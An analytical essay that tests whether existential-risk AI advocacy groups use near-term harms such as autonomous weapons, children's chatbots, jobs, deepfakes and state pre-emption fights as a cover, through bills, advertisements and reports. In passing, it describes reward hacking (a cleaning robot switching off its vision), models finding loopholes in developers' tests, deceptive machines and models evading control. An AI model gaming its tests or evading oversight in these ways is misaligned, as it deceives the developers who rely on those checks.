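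The guide for diplomats is less open. It objects to autonomous weapons because they blur responsibility for war crimes, destabilise international relations, hand life-and-death decisions to machines, invite hacking and behave unpredictably. Its account of a treaty's benefits does not mention AGI or a precedent for governing it. The guide does not misrepresent FLI's motives, because it explains why states should want a treaty and makes no claim about why FLI wants one. But a diplomat whose government hopes to build AGI without international interference might well have wanted to know that the guide's publisher saw the treaty as practice for stopping that. The omission is hard to justify, because FLI could have disclosed this in a sentence and most diplomats would probably not have minded. For the same reason, it is not very serious.

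The public and effective altruists also heard the same belief with different emphasis. The 2018 pledge declared that the decision to take a life "should never be delegated to a machine", while Aguirre told effective altruists that such concerns did not come foremost in an overall calculation. He still called delegation a deep moral error in the same passage. A campaigner who had joined because of the pledge might be disappointed by his forum post, but it would not show that FLI had lied to her.

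FLI's proposals fit the harm it describes. Its guide proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and limits on where and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want nearly the same rules, and the latter's demands appear in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). FLI has not tried to add a clause about training large AI models to the proposed treaty. Whatever FLI hopes the treaty will lead to, a government that signed it would be agreeing only to rules about weapons.

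FLI has also kept up its weapons campaign for 11 years. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures according to FLI's list of open letters, and superintelligence became its main campaign. Yet in September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York, with six governments and the Red Cross among the other sponsors, where ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. If FLI had valued the weapons talks only as a rehearsal for AGI, it would have had little reason to continue by then, since 13 years of discussion had not led to negotiations. An organisation can keep a programme going out of habit or for the diplomatic contacts, but the length of the campaign makes it less likely that FLI's concern was a pretence.

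It is harder to show that FLI gave up anything for the cause. Aguirre mentions hearing from sceptics that opposing these weapons would annoy the American military and reduce advocates' influence on other matters. Losing that influence would be a real sacrifice for a group that secretly cared only about AGI. But Aguirre thought the argument "terribly misguided" because he believed a treaty would serve American security, so he was not knowingly making that sacrifice.

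In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house to look for a compromise. They considered banning only weapons below a certain size and explosive payload, which would rule out swarms of small drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. If FLI had only wanted a precedent for AGI, it should have welcomed any agreement those powers might sign. Russell thought the compromise better than nothing but disliked it, because it would accept in principle that machines may decide whom to kill. In its position paper the following June, FLI still called an outright ban the best outcome but left room for lesser measures. It may have favored a ban on principle, or simply asked for one as an opening bid.

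The choice of where to negotiate separates the two aims more clearly. A rehearsal for governing AGI needs the countries that might build it, and in 2020 FLI wanted a treaty that included "a critical mass" of the leading AI powers. By 2024 FLI was calling the CCW's suitability "questionable at best" in its guide and pointing to the General Assembly, where a majority can act without the United States or Russia. FLI argued that such a treaty would still help keep the weapons from armed groups and create a norm that outsiders might follow, as the treaty on landmines had done. Aguirre called for a General Assembly treaty at a conference in Vienna that April, according to Focus' *Час роботів-вбивць уже настав*, a Ukrainian report. That route offers more to civilians in small wars than to anyone hoping to restrain an American AGI project. FLI's choice counts only modestly in its favour, because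 the great powers were already refusing to provide the precedent for AGI that FLI would be giving up.

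## Child safety, deepfakes, jobs and data centres

A chatbot that flatters lonely teenagers can ruin a family, but it won't cause a global catastrophe, as swarms of autonomous weapons might. Existential-risk advocates who campaign on children, deepfakes or jobs therefore either care about those problems for their own sake or expect the campaigns to help prevent a catastrophe. Writers on their side have publicly discussed the second motive, sometimes bluntly.

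### Child safety

Parents whose children died by suicide or harmed themselves after talking to chatbots have sued AI companies, and American politicians of both parties have responded with bills. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that 90 per cent of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the industry's growth. The nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer, which covers AI policy. The article suggests that child safety laws could also reduce dangers from the most advanced ("frontier") AI by making companies disclose more about their models and test them before release.

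California nearly passed such a law, Assembly Bill 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. The bill originally required companies that make AI models to have their products audited for safety. Common Sense Media, an organisation that campaigns on children and technology, lobbied for a strong version. A weaker one reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it in October 2025. Transformer reports that he vetoed it because such a sweeping law might unintentionally bar minors from chatbots altogether.

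Common Sense Media had its own reasons for wanting the audit clause. Danny Weiss, its chief advocacy officer, compared AI models to car seats, which a manufacturer has to test and cannot sell if the child flies through the window. He also called age checks "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids", and age checks have no bearing on extinction. Newsom's objection was also about young people, since he worried that teenagers would lose access to chatbots. A critic might well think the clause revealed the real motive of the bill's existential-risk backers, because the same testing could look for models that help people make biological weapons. But an investigator who asks whether a measure fits the harm it is meant to prevent should expect that some measures will also address another harm.

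Weiss, a child-safety campaigner, also saw a tactical advantage in the alliance. He told Transformer that "the kids angle" had got people talking about safety in a debate about beating China. His reasoning was instrumental, but it would be unreasonable to call him insincere for it.

Others doubted that the two causes fit together so well. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, was glad that politicians took children's safety seriously but feared a patchwork of laws that each handled a different risk differently. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that covered risks to children along with other risks. The article concedes that a ban on marketing emotionally manipulative chatbots to children would do little for adults and even less about wider dangers.

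Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, went further than Transformer in *AI & Child Safety*. He called the public anger over teenage suicides a "promising policy window" that advocates should use to push for broader rules. He gave three reasons why narrow rules would fail to protect even children. Age limits do not work, because children lie about their age, open new accounts, pester their parents or move to worse products. Once a narrow rule exists, a company can blame any later death on the child, the parents or the school. The underlying problem is that these systems become very good at persuading the people who rely on them, which affects adults too and will get worse as the systems learn more about their users. He proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to enforce them. He wrote of the wider debate, "If child safety gets us there, I'll be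 happy to take it."

Leicht's claim that age limits "really work nowhere" is too strong. Some children get round them, but they may still protect others, and someone who already wants broad regulation will easily believe that narrow regulation fails. Still, parents can check his argument because it is about their own children. He also describes private regulation as promising for near-term harms rather than long-term risks, so his remedy addresses the problem he describes. He has not lied to parents about what he wants, though a grieving parent might dislike hearing her grief called a policy window.

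Some people who fear advanced AI dislike child safety as a cause. In an online discussion among them, one participant called it a bad thing to focus on, saying that most activism in its name does a great deal of harm and would help with AI only by luck. Another agreed that certain demands made by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, made no sense as a response to the dangers of AI, but defended the alliance, arguing that children's campaigners are among the few who have won limits on what AI can do that companies actually enforce. The same person also worried that parental controls on screen time were doing too little about insomnia, depression and self-harm. The reply therefore combines a strategic reason for the alliance with concern for children themselves, and it is a fairly believable example of mixed motives because there were no parents there to impress.

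In Utah, a bill from Republican legislator Doug Fiefia would have required the largest AI developers to publish a public safety plan, as well as a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill named the two duties separately, so a colleague could support one and ask questions about the other. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate after the White House told the state's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

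### Jobs and data centres

Far more people worry about losing their jobs than about superintelligence, so jobs should be a tempting issue for any campaigner who wants to draw a crowd. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a real crowd of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, with signs such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH". On that evidence, the protesters passed up the more popular slogan about jobs.

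According to the article, existential-risk advocates have long feared that everyday concerns would push extinction out of legislation, and they were wrong to. This fear reverses the charge that talk of extinction distracts from near-term harms. The article argues that worries about work, cyberattacks and surveillance "may be the gateway" through which people come to consider extinction. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, told the magazine that these are "the things that people are feeling right now", and that people who feel them may also believe in Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

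For some advocates, lost jobs are part of the danger itself, even if "gateway" sounds like an admission that jobs are bait. The article connects job losses to gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over what they do. Anyone who believes that has a sincere reason to care about layoffs, though not quite the same reason as a union. Someone who warns of mass unemployment because it polls well, while privately expecting few job losses, would be lying.

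Existential-risk groups and unions have mostly worked together on who may regulate AI. In May 2026 FLI and Encode AI joined the American Federation of Teachers, the National Employment Law Project and Greenpeace USA in signing a letter to a member of Congress. A few weeks later Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, held a press conference with union leaders on the same issue, according to its *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. Both efforts defended the right of states to pass AI laws. Groups could easily take part in good faith without endorsing a forecast of unemployment, so these alliances are rather poor evidence of how much an existential-risk group cares about workers.

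The temptation to use bad arguments is stronger with data centres, because someone who wants to slow AI down benefits whenever a town refuses one, whether or not the town is right about the water or the electricity bills. Local opponents have also become powerful. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November 2026 elections. Transformer names Bernie Sanders, young influencers and residents who oppose data centres near their homes as leaders of the populist backlash, and says that extinction entered the conversation only recently. The May letter does not mention data centres, even though Greenpeace signed it. An existential-risk group that joined a local campaign would pass the test if it repeated only the complaints it believed and told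 residents that it also wanted less computing power for AI.

### Deepfakes and the defence of state laws

FLI and ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, have campaigned for deepfake laws that would hold liable the companies that supply the tools as well as the people who misuse them. This liability fits the harm because many abusers can use the same product. It would also make developers legally responsible for what their models do, which existential-risk advocates want for other reasons, so they would have reason to make the same demand even if they didn't care about the victims.

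A group's response when deepfake laws are under threat is better evidence of its sincerity. States have passed most of the American laws on AI, and since 2025 Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to override them through pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Common Sense Media, Encode AI, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led a coalition against the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium. ARI also opposed it. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, warned in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* that the moratorium threatened "transparency requirements, rules for youth online, and protections for artists and creators". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the moratorium.

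In the spring of 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began negotiating with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the leading House advocate of pre-emption. The letter that FLI and Encode AI signed, dated 21 May and published by Tech Oversight (2026), urged her to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws". More than 40 organisations signed it, many run by parents or by survivors of abuse. It said pre-emption could threaten a Massachusetts law against deepfake revenge pornography and laws on children's use of social media.

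The letter doesn't mention extinction or even advanced AI going wrong. FLI's silence is understandable, since dozens of other groups had to approve the joint letter and anyone in Congress who works on AI could find out what FLI mainly fears. It is still a little odd, because a frightening new AI model had led Trahan to join the talks, and she might have wanted to know what an organisation devoted to such dangers thought of the safety half of her bill.

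### The Great American AI Act

Trahan and Obernolte published that bill as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It looks like the divergence case that critics of existential-risk advocates should want, because Congress would regulate the most dangerous AI and, in return, states would lose many of their own AI laws, including some that protect people now.

The draft covered companies that earn at least $500 million a year and have trained a frontier model. They would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and submit to audits by independent, government-licensed organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the Commerce Department, would write the detailed rules for audits and receive $100 million a year. For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model,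 but they would keep their general laws and their laws on how people deploy and use AI.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thought the federal audits would be much better than those in Illinois. Under the Illinois law, an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, so he expected auditors to compete by being lenient. Federal officials could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a bad auditor's licence.

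Bullock's complaint about the pre-emption clause depended on how courts would read "specifically regulating". They might ask only whether a state law mentions AI development, or whether it has the effect of controlling it. Bullock expected the second, because the Supreme Court had already taken that approach. Congress had barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and when California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, the Court held that the ban in effect regulated the slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law about how companies offer chatbots to children if the only practical way to obey it was to train the model differently.

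The table gives his view of several laws. It also uses answers from Trahan's office that Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

| State measure | What it does | Would the June draft override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Require safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Yes, and federal versions would take their place |
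| Texas's AI law, TRAIGA | Forbids developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly, in Bullock's view |
| California's AB 2013 | Makes developers publish summaries of their training data | Yes, according to Trahan's office and Bullock |
| Parts of California's SB 942 | Require watermarks on AI content | Yes, according to Trahan's office |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Protects children who use chatbots | Possibly, in Bullock's view |

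Neither list includes the Massachusetts law that FLI and its allies had mentioned. That law would probably have survived, because a ban on sharing fake sexual images concerns what people do with AI after its release. The signatories could not have been sure of that, since they wrote two weeks before the text came out. The draft did put some protection against deepfakes at risk, including the Texas law and the watermarking rule, which would have been better examples.

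### Who would make the trade

FLI and Encode AI had refused before they saw the terms. ARI attacked the draft on the day it appeared. Carson called restricting the states "a generational mistake" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). ARI's own statement said that laws protecting artists, civil rights and children online were at stake (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, raised similar objections on behalf of workers. Two technology trade associations supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

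The refusal doesn't prove that these groups care about harms other than extinction, because a group that cared only about extinction could also have refused, for reasons that people on their own side have explained. It does seem to count in their favour, since such a group should have been tempted if it thought the bill would reduce the risk of extinction.

Leicht admits in *The Flood* that he liked the draft. He thinks the safety groups turned it down for two tactical reasons. They believed that the public was growing more worried and that they would get a better deal later. They also depended on the broad alliance that had beaten the moratorium in 2025, and most of its members, including child-safety groups and unions, "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety". Bullock adds a third reason, that the draft would block stronger frontier laws that states might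 pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI grows more dangerous. He considers this much more important than the loss of any existing law.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group concerned only with extinction would reject such a draft seven times in ten, and a group that also cared about children would do so nine times in ten. An observer who began with even odds and then saw a group reject the draft would be only 56 per cent confident that the group cared about children.

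Bullock expects that "an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community" would support the draft or stay neutral if it overrode only the state laws on frontier safety and replaced them with federal ones. He expects the same of other opponents, such as child-safety advocates. This "one-to-one" deal would leave state laws on near-term harms in place, so accepting it would not betray children. He argued against the wider trade partly on political grounds, saying that it made no sense to strike down popular child-safety laws for a bill that contained none. But he also writes that states will need to deal with local harms that nobody can yet foresee.

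A reply to Bullock, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, complained that making a deal is harder "when stakeholders don't agree on what deal is being offered". In June, they did disagree. Trahan said that the bill did "nothing to inhibit states' ability around deployment", while Bullock thought judges would strike down some laws that claimed to be about deployment. Someone who believed Trahan would think the groups were giving up a real improvement in safety for the sake of an alliance, while someone who believed Bullock would think they were protecting Texan and Idahoan children, among others, but both could be wrong about the groups' reasons.

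The next version removed most of the conflict. On 23 July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the frontier rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the Act would stop states from adding duties for developers in only three areas (risk transparency, audits and incident reporting) and expressly spares protections for minors. According to BillTrack50, it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is nearly the trade Bullock had asked for. The change removed the main objection of any organisation that had opposed the June version only because of the children.

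Opinion did shift somewhat. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that praised the new bill, and in August a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for federal and state safety laws, called for a federal framework in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). The manager admitted to having "a direct stake" in the outcome. On 19 November Trahan proposed to go further and let any state law stand if it protected people more than the federal law, though she had not yet released the full text. Fiefia was still unhappy at a panel on 1 December, where he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he was content to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government if states kept control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

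### The advertisements

ARI spent a six-figure sum in June on two advertisements in Trahan's district. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes them with some disgust. In one, "Amazing Grace" plays over headlines about a boy whose mother says a chatbot led him to kill himself, a chatbot that hinted a child should kill his parents, and another that may have advised a school gunman. The other begins with 1960s civil rights marches and says that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan "is taking their side".

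MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* gives the campaign's purpose as mobilising voters for "guardrails on AI" and telling Trahan not to freeze state laws. The advertisements do ask for that, but they give a false impression of the bill, and Carson knew it was false. He acknowledged in the *Boston Globe* that the bill "does not ban every state AI law" and that it preserved general laws and many rules on deployed AI. It left general civil rights statutes alone, but a reasonable viewer of the second advertisement would have concluded that Trahan wanted to weaken them. The first advertisement is easier to defend because the bill might really have overridden laws on children's chatbots, though the school shooting seems to be there mainly to horrify.

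Leicht makes a different complaint, that the campaign was "silent on the safety merits" of the bill. Trahan's rules for frontier companies followed an approach that Carson had helped to develop, so ARI was campaigning hard against a bill that contained part of what it wanted. Whether this silence hid a motive depends on what ARI mainly cares about. Leicht calls it the "premier safety advocacy group" and connects it with Public First, a network of political action committees, which raise money for American elections. ARI describes itself as a public-interest group concerned with emerging technologies. If its main concern is existential risk, viewers in Massachusetts had no way to know that. Otherwise, the charge that existential-risk advocates are insincere does not apply to ARI, and the fair criticism is that it exaggerated.

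The other side spent far more. Leading the Future, a network of committees backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer. FLI and Encode AI signed the May letter to Trahan, which said the network was "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on the elections, more than the network had claimed a few weeks earlier.

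Leicht thinks the industry's spending has frightened some candidates into not discussing AI. Advertisements can have that effect without misleading anyone. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Building America's Future, a pro-Trump group, also ran a six-figure campaign for a single federal standard, and that its supporters argued state laws would let Democrats shape AI policy and hand the lead in innovation to China. The group was open about wanting to override the states. The argument about China does not justify preventing states from protecting children from chatbots.

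### The opposite trade

The White House has offered near-term protections in exchange for pre-emption. Its framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress to override state laws and emphasised child safety and data centres, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. It did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A month earlier, the administration had helped to kill Fiefia's bill, including its child protection plan.

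By June the White House and Republicans in Congress were working on a legislative package. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said it would include the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from digital copying (IAPP, *A view from DC*). A spokesperson denied that the package was "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

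Rejecting this package would not show that FLI cares any less about children, though critics of existential-risk advocates could treat the package as a better divergence case than Trahan's draft. Children and performers would gain federal laws, while the states might lose laws that include their rules on frontier AI, so a refusal might seem to sacrifice children to protect laws about superintelligence. But FLI would be making the same choice as about fifteen children's and parents' organisations. They signed the May letter, which had already ruled out any deal that overrode state AI laws, because they judged that the states would protect children better than Congress.

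## When a broad list of harms is a cover

Whether an agenda's broad list of harms is a cover depends partly on its drafters' intentions, which are hard to establish. But anyone can read the document and check whether its measures go beyond what the stated harms justify, so that is the best place to begin. If every measure in a bill makes sense as a response to the harms it names, the bill is not a cover, whatever its drafters privately hoped.

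### Reading a bill clause by clause

The preamble to a bill on children's chatbots might describe teenagers who harmed themselves after talking to chatbots and mention no other danger. An investigator would then ask, for each clause, whether a legislator who cared only about those teenagers would have a good reason to vote for it as written.

| Clause | Would the harm to children justify it alone? |
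|---|---|
| A chatbot must direct anyone who talks about suicide to a crisis line | Yes |
| Before release, companies must test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, and an outside auditor must check the results | Yes |
| Companies may not dismiss employees who report dangers to children | Yes |
| Anyone who plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must first register with the state | No |
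| The regulator may halt the training of a registered model that it considers a severe danger | No |

The registration clause fails because the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger for children. Suppose a start-up builds a companion app on a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold, and two million teenagers use it. The clause would not cover the app, but it would require registration for a model that crosses the threshold and serves only research chemists. Someone worried about children would count young users instead. Counting operations makes sense if the worry is that models could help to make biological weapons or escape human control, because the count is a rough measure of how capable a model will be and a company can estimate it before training starts.

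The testing clause might also please people who fear extinction, as the audit clause in California's AB 1064 did, but it passes because parents would want it anyway.

A clause that fails may still have an innocent explanation. The drafter may have copied it from another bill, or used computing power as a crude way to spare small companies. The investigator can test this by proposing an amendment that replaces the computing threshold with, say, 100,000 users under 18. Sponsors who only wanted to spare small companies would lose nothing by accepting. If they fight for the original wording, they want something else from it and should explain what. The bill would no longer be a cover if the sponsors stated in the preamble that it also addresses catastrophic risks from advanced models. Opponents could then argue about whether those risks justify the last two clauses.

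The method works badly when a document is vague about its harms. A preamble about "the safety of the public" would justify all five clauses and almost any other. In that case the investigator should ask the sponsors which harms they have in mind and test the clauses against their answer.

### A cleaning robot and a research fund

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out a programme of research on accidents. It described five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because that was the quickest route. It might switch off its own vision so that it found no mess to clean, which is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the job. People might not be able to check its work often enough. The robot might also experiment by putting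 a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or take habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace these everyday problems back to fears about superintelligence. They connect the broken vase with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip problem, in which a machine with a harmless goal destroys everything else in pursuit of it. They connect reward hacking with the deceptive machines imagined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of the existential-risk movement, and the checking problem with the difficulty of supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. If they are right, a critic might argue that the cleaning robot example hides a concern about superintelligence.

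"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have been a poor cover for concern about superintelligence, because it discussed the subject in its introduction. Amodei and colleagues explained that they were setting extreme scenarios aside because these can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They later described the groups that study superintelligence, and expected their own work to help with risks "both short- and long-term". Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, acknowledged a grant from a Future of Life Institute programme. Anyone who read to the end knew about the connection to superintelligence research, but not how worried each author was.

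The proposals mostly fit ordinary products. One was to train a speech recogniser that detects when it has failed to understand an accent. Another would penalise a machine for gaining influence over its surroundings even if it never used that influence, which seems to be more than an office robot needs. The example given is a robot that should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, and that is a modest reason to develop a mathematical theory of influence. But these were only research suggestions, which nobody had to follow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases, even though it was looking for aspects of each case that the original scheme did not handle properly.

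In 2023, existential-risk money went into a US government research programme. The National Science Foundation, which funds scientific research, invited American universities and nonprofits to compete for $20 million over two years under *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. It put the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures at the top of the call. Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant to the programme under the heading "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". If that was all the private money, it was a quarter of the total.

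The programme description mentions health care, criminal justice and finance, but not extinction. Some of its wording would be familiar to anyone who fears advanced AI, such as the warning about systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and the interest in reading a model's internal logic. A hospital would have reason to share both concerns. Software that schedules appointments might learn to shorten the waiting list by discouraging the sickest patients, and the hospital would want to know that before using it.

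Applicants could therefore see who was paying, but had to look at the donor's website to learn why. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* announced awards and named both donors again. The call also barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal, even unpaid. The call would have been better if it had given the donors' reason, but the programme was not a cover, because the research it funded was a sensible answer to the failures it described.

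### The International AI Safety Report

After their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a series of reports that is the nearest thing to an official list of AI harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers eight kinds of risk from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The page numbers in its table of contents show roughly how much space each risk gets.

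| Risk | Pages |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 |
| Influence and manipulation | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 |
| Loss of human autonomy, including dependence on companion apps | 7 |
| Fake content and crime | 5 |
| Unreliable systems | 5 |
| Jobs | 5 |

Loss of control and biological and chemical weapons, the subjects closest to existential risk, take up 15 of the 51 pages in the chapter on risks, or 29 per cent. Including cyberattacks raises the share to 43 per cent, but criminals already use AI for those, so they are also a near-term harm. Most of the chapter is about things that are happening now or could happen soon.

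A suspicious reader could answer that a list meant as a cover would also surround the extreme danger with familiar ones. The longest section is about loss of control, though the writers thought in February 2026 that existing systems were not capable of causing it. Scams and fake sexual images, which they call well documented, share a five-page section. But the writers say they concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do because policymakers have the least evidence about those.

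The first edition, in 2025, dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves them out and says so in a footnote. This change is also hard to reconcile with the charge of a cover, because writers who wanted to use near-term harms that way would have kept them.

The chair, Yoshua Bengio, had ultimate responsibility for the text. He is a Canadian computer scientist well known for warning that people could lose control of AI. One of the two lead writers, Carina Prunkl, had argued in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were misleading. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who shares Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is publicly sceptical of them. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to comment on drafts. The British government owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute supplied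 part of the secretariat.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they propose no measures that could go beyond the stated harms. They could still influence a minister through their choice of which risk-management methods to describe. A minister who reads the introduction will at least know which risks they set out to cover and which they left to others.

### The laws in California and New York

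The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, addresses catastrophic risk rather than a broad range of harms. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

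The duties follow from that definition. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage the risks of their frontier models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The law also protects employees who report safety violations.

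Members could easily have learned what SB 53 was for from a committee analysis for the California Assembly. It began with the bill's predecessor, SB 1047, which was meant to prevent "the potential catastrophic harms that many experts have warned of". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and set up a working group, whose recommendations SB 53 follows. The analysis called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

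Another analysis, for the California Legislature, lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the source of SB 53. The first two work on the risks of AI, while the third campaigns mainly on economic policy. One clause of the bill creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing service meant to expand "safe and equitable AI research". Cheaper computing for universities would not do much to prevent a catastrophe, and someone who wanted to slow AI down might oppose it. So the part of SB 53 that its stated danger does not justify is an economic measure, the opposite of what a critic looking for a cover would expect.

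New York's RAISE Act, whose chief sponsors were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, also requires safety plans and incident reports from large developers. Its full name, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, is a little misleading, because a voter might expect it to cover schools. But the text that the legislature passed in June 2025 was clear that it was about "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Like SB 53, it contained almost nothing about deepfakes or children's chatbots.

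These are all prominent documents, written in the expectation of hostile readers. A cover would be more likely in an obscure bill that few people examine before the vote, so finding no cover in these documents is only weak evidence about the rest of the movement's work.

### Honest reasons for breadth

Many harms have the same cause. A company that rushes a chatbot to market may miss both that it encourages suicidal thoughts in teenagers and that it gives good advice on growing pathogens. The cleaning robot's trick has become a problem for real models too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now find loopholes in developers' tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Tests without such loopholes would be useful whatever the danger.

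The same remedy can also appeal to people who rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller note that AI ethics researchers want companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, while AI safety researchers want to understand what happens inside a model. Both are trying to deal with opaque systems. A law that funded such research would look suspiciously broad only to someone who assumed that one group must be using the other.

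People can agree on a measure while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements in AI policy when a practical problem is urgent and the deeper disagreement is unlikely to end soon. It cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that depended on one.

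Stix and Maas give disinformation as one example. One person may want rules against it to protect the next election, while another worries about whether a society full of false information could respond sensibly to a catastrophe. Similarly, some people would support limits on technology that shapes people's opinions because they value privacy, and others because they fear that one generation could fix its values on all later ones. Stix and Maas also mention the campaign on military AI, in which FLI worked alongside activists and lawyers with different concerns.

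Such an agreement is a cover if one side does not know, and could not easily learn, that the others have different reasons. The parents who support a testing law lose nothing if their allies also fear biological weapons and tell them so.

Stix and Maas's advice makes this harder. They want people who work on AI policy to act as a "united front", because policymakers may treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. A united front would be honest about the measure but could mislead people about the reasons for supporting it. A minister who thinks 50 experts share one fear, when they have two quite different ones, will not expect half of them to return next year with a much larger request. Matthijs Maas worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so a critic could add that the advice suits his side, though it would suit the other side equally well whenever that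 side needed votes.

### Who sets the priorities

Even an open agreement can let one side's concerns override the other's. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that this can happen in a framework that looks like a "balanced synthesis". They have in mind people who multiply the chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. Even a 1 per cent chance then outweighs any harm to people alive today, so no evidence about present harms can change the ranking. Loi and colleagues conclude that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as such calculations dominate.

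The National Science Foundation's programme gives their objection some support. It names criminal justice as a field where AI must be safe, then lists what safety includes: robustness, reliability under uncertainty or human error, resilience to rare disasters, and good behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention discrimination, which many critics of AI in criminal justice complain about. A researcher who studies bias in sentencing software might have read the list and decided not to apply, though nobody had deceived her.

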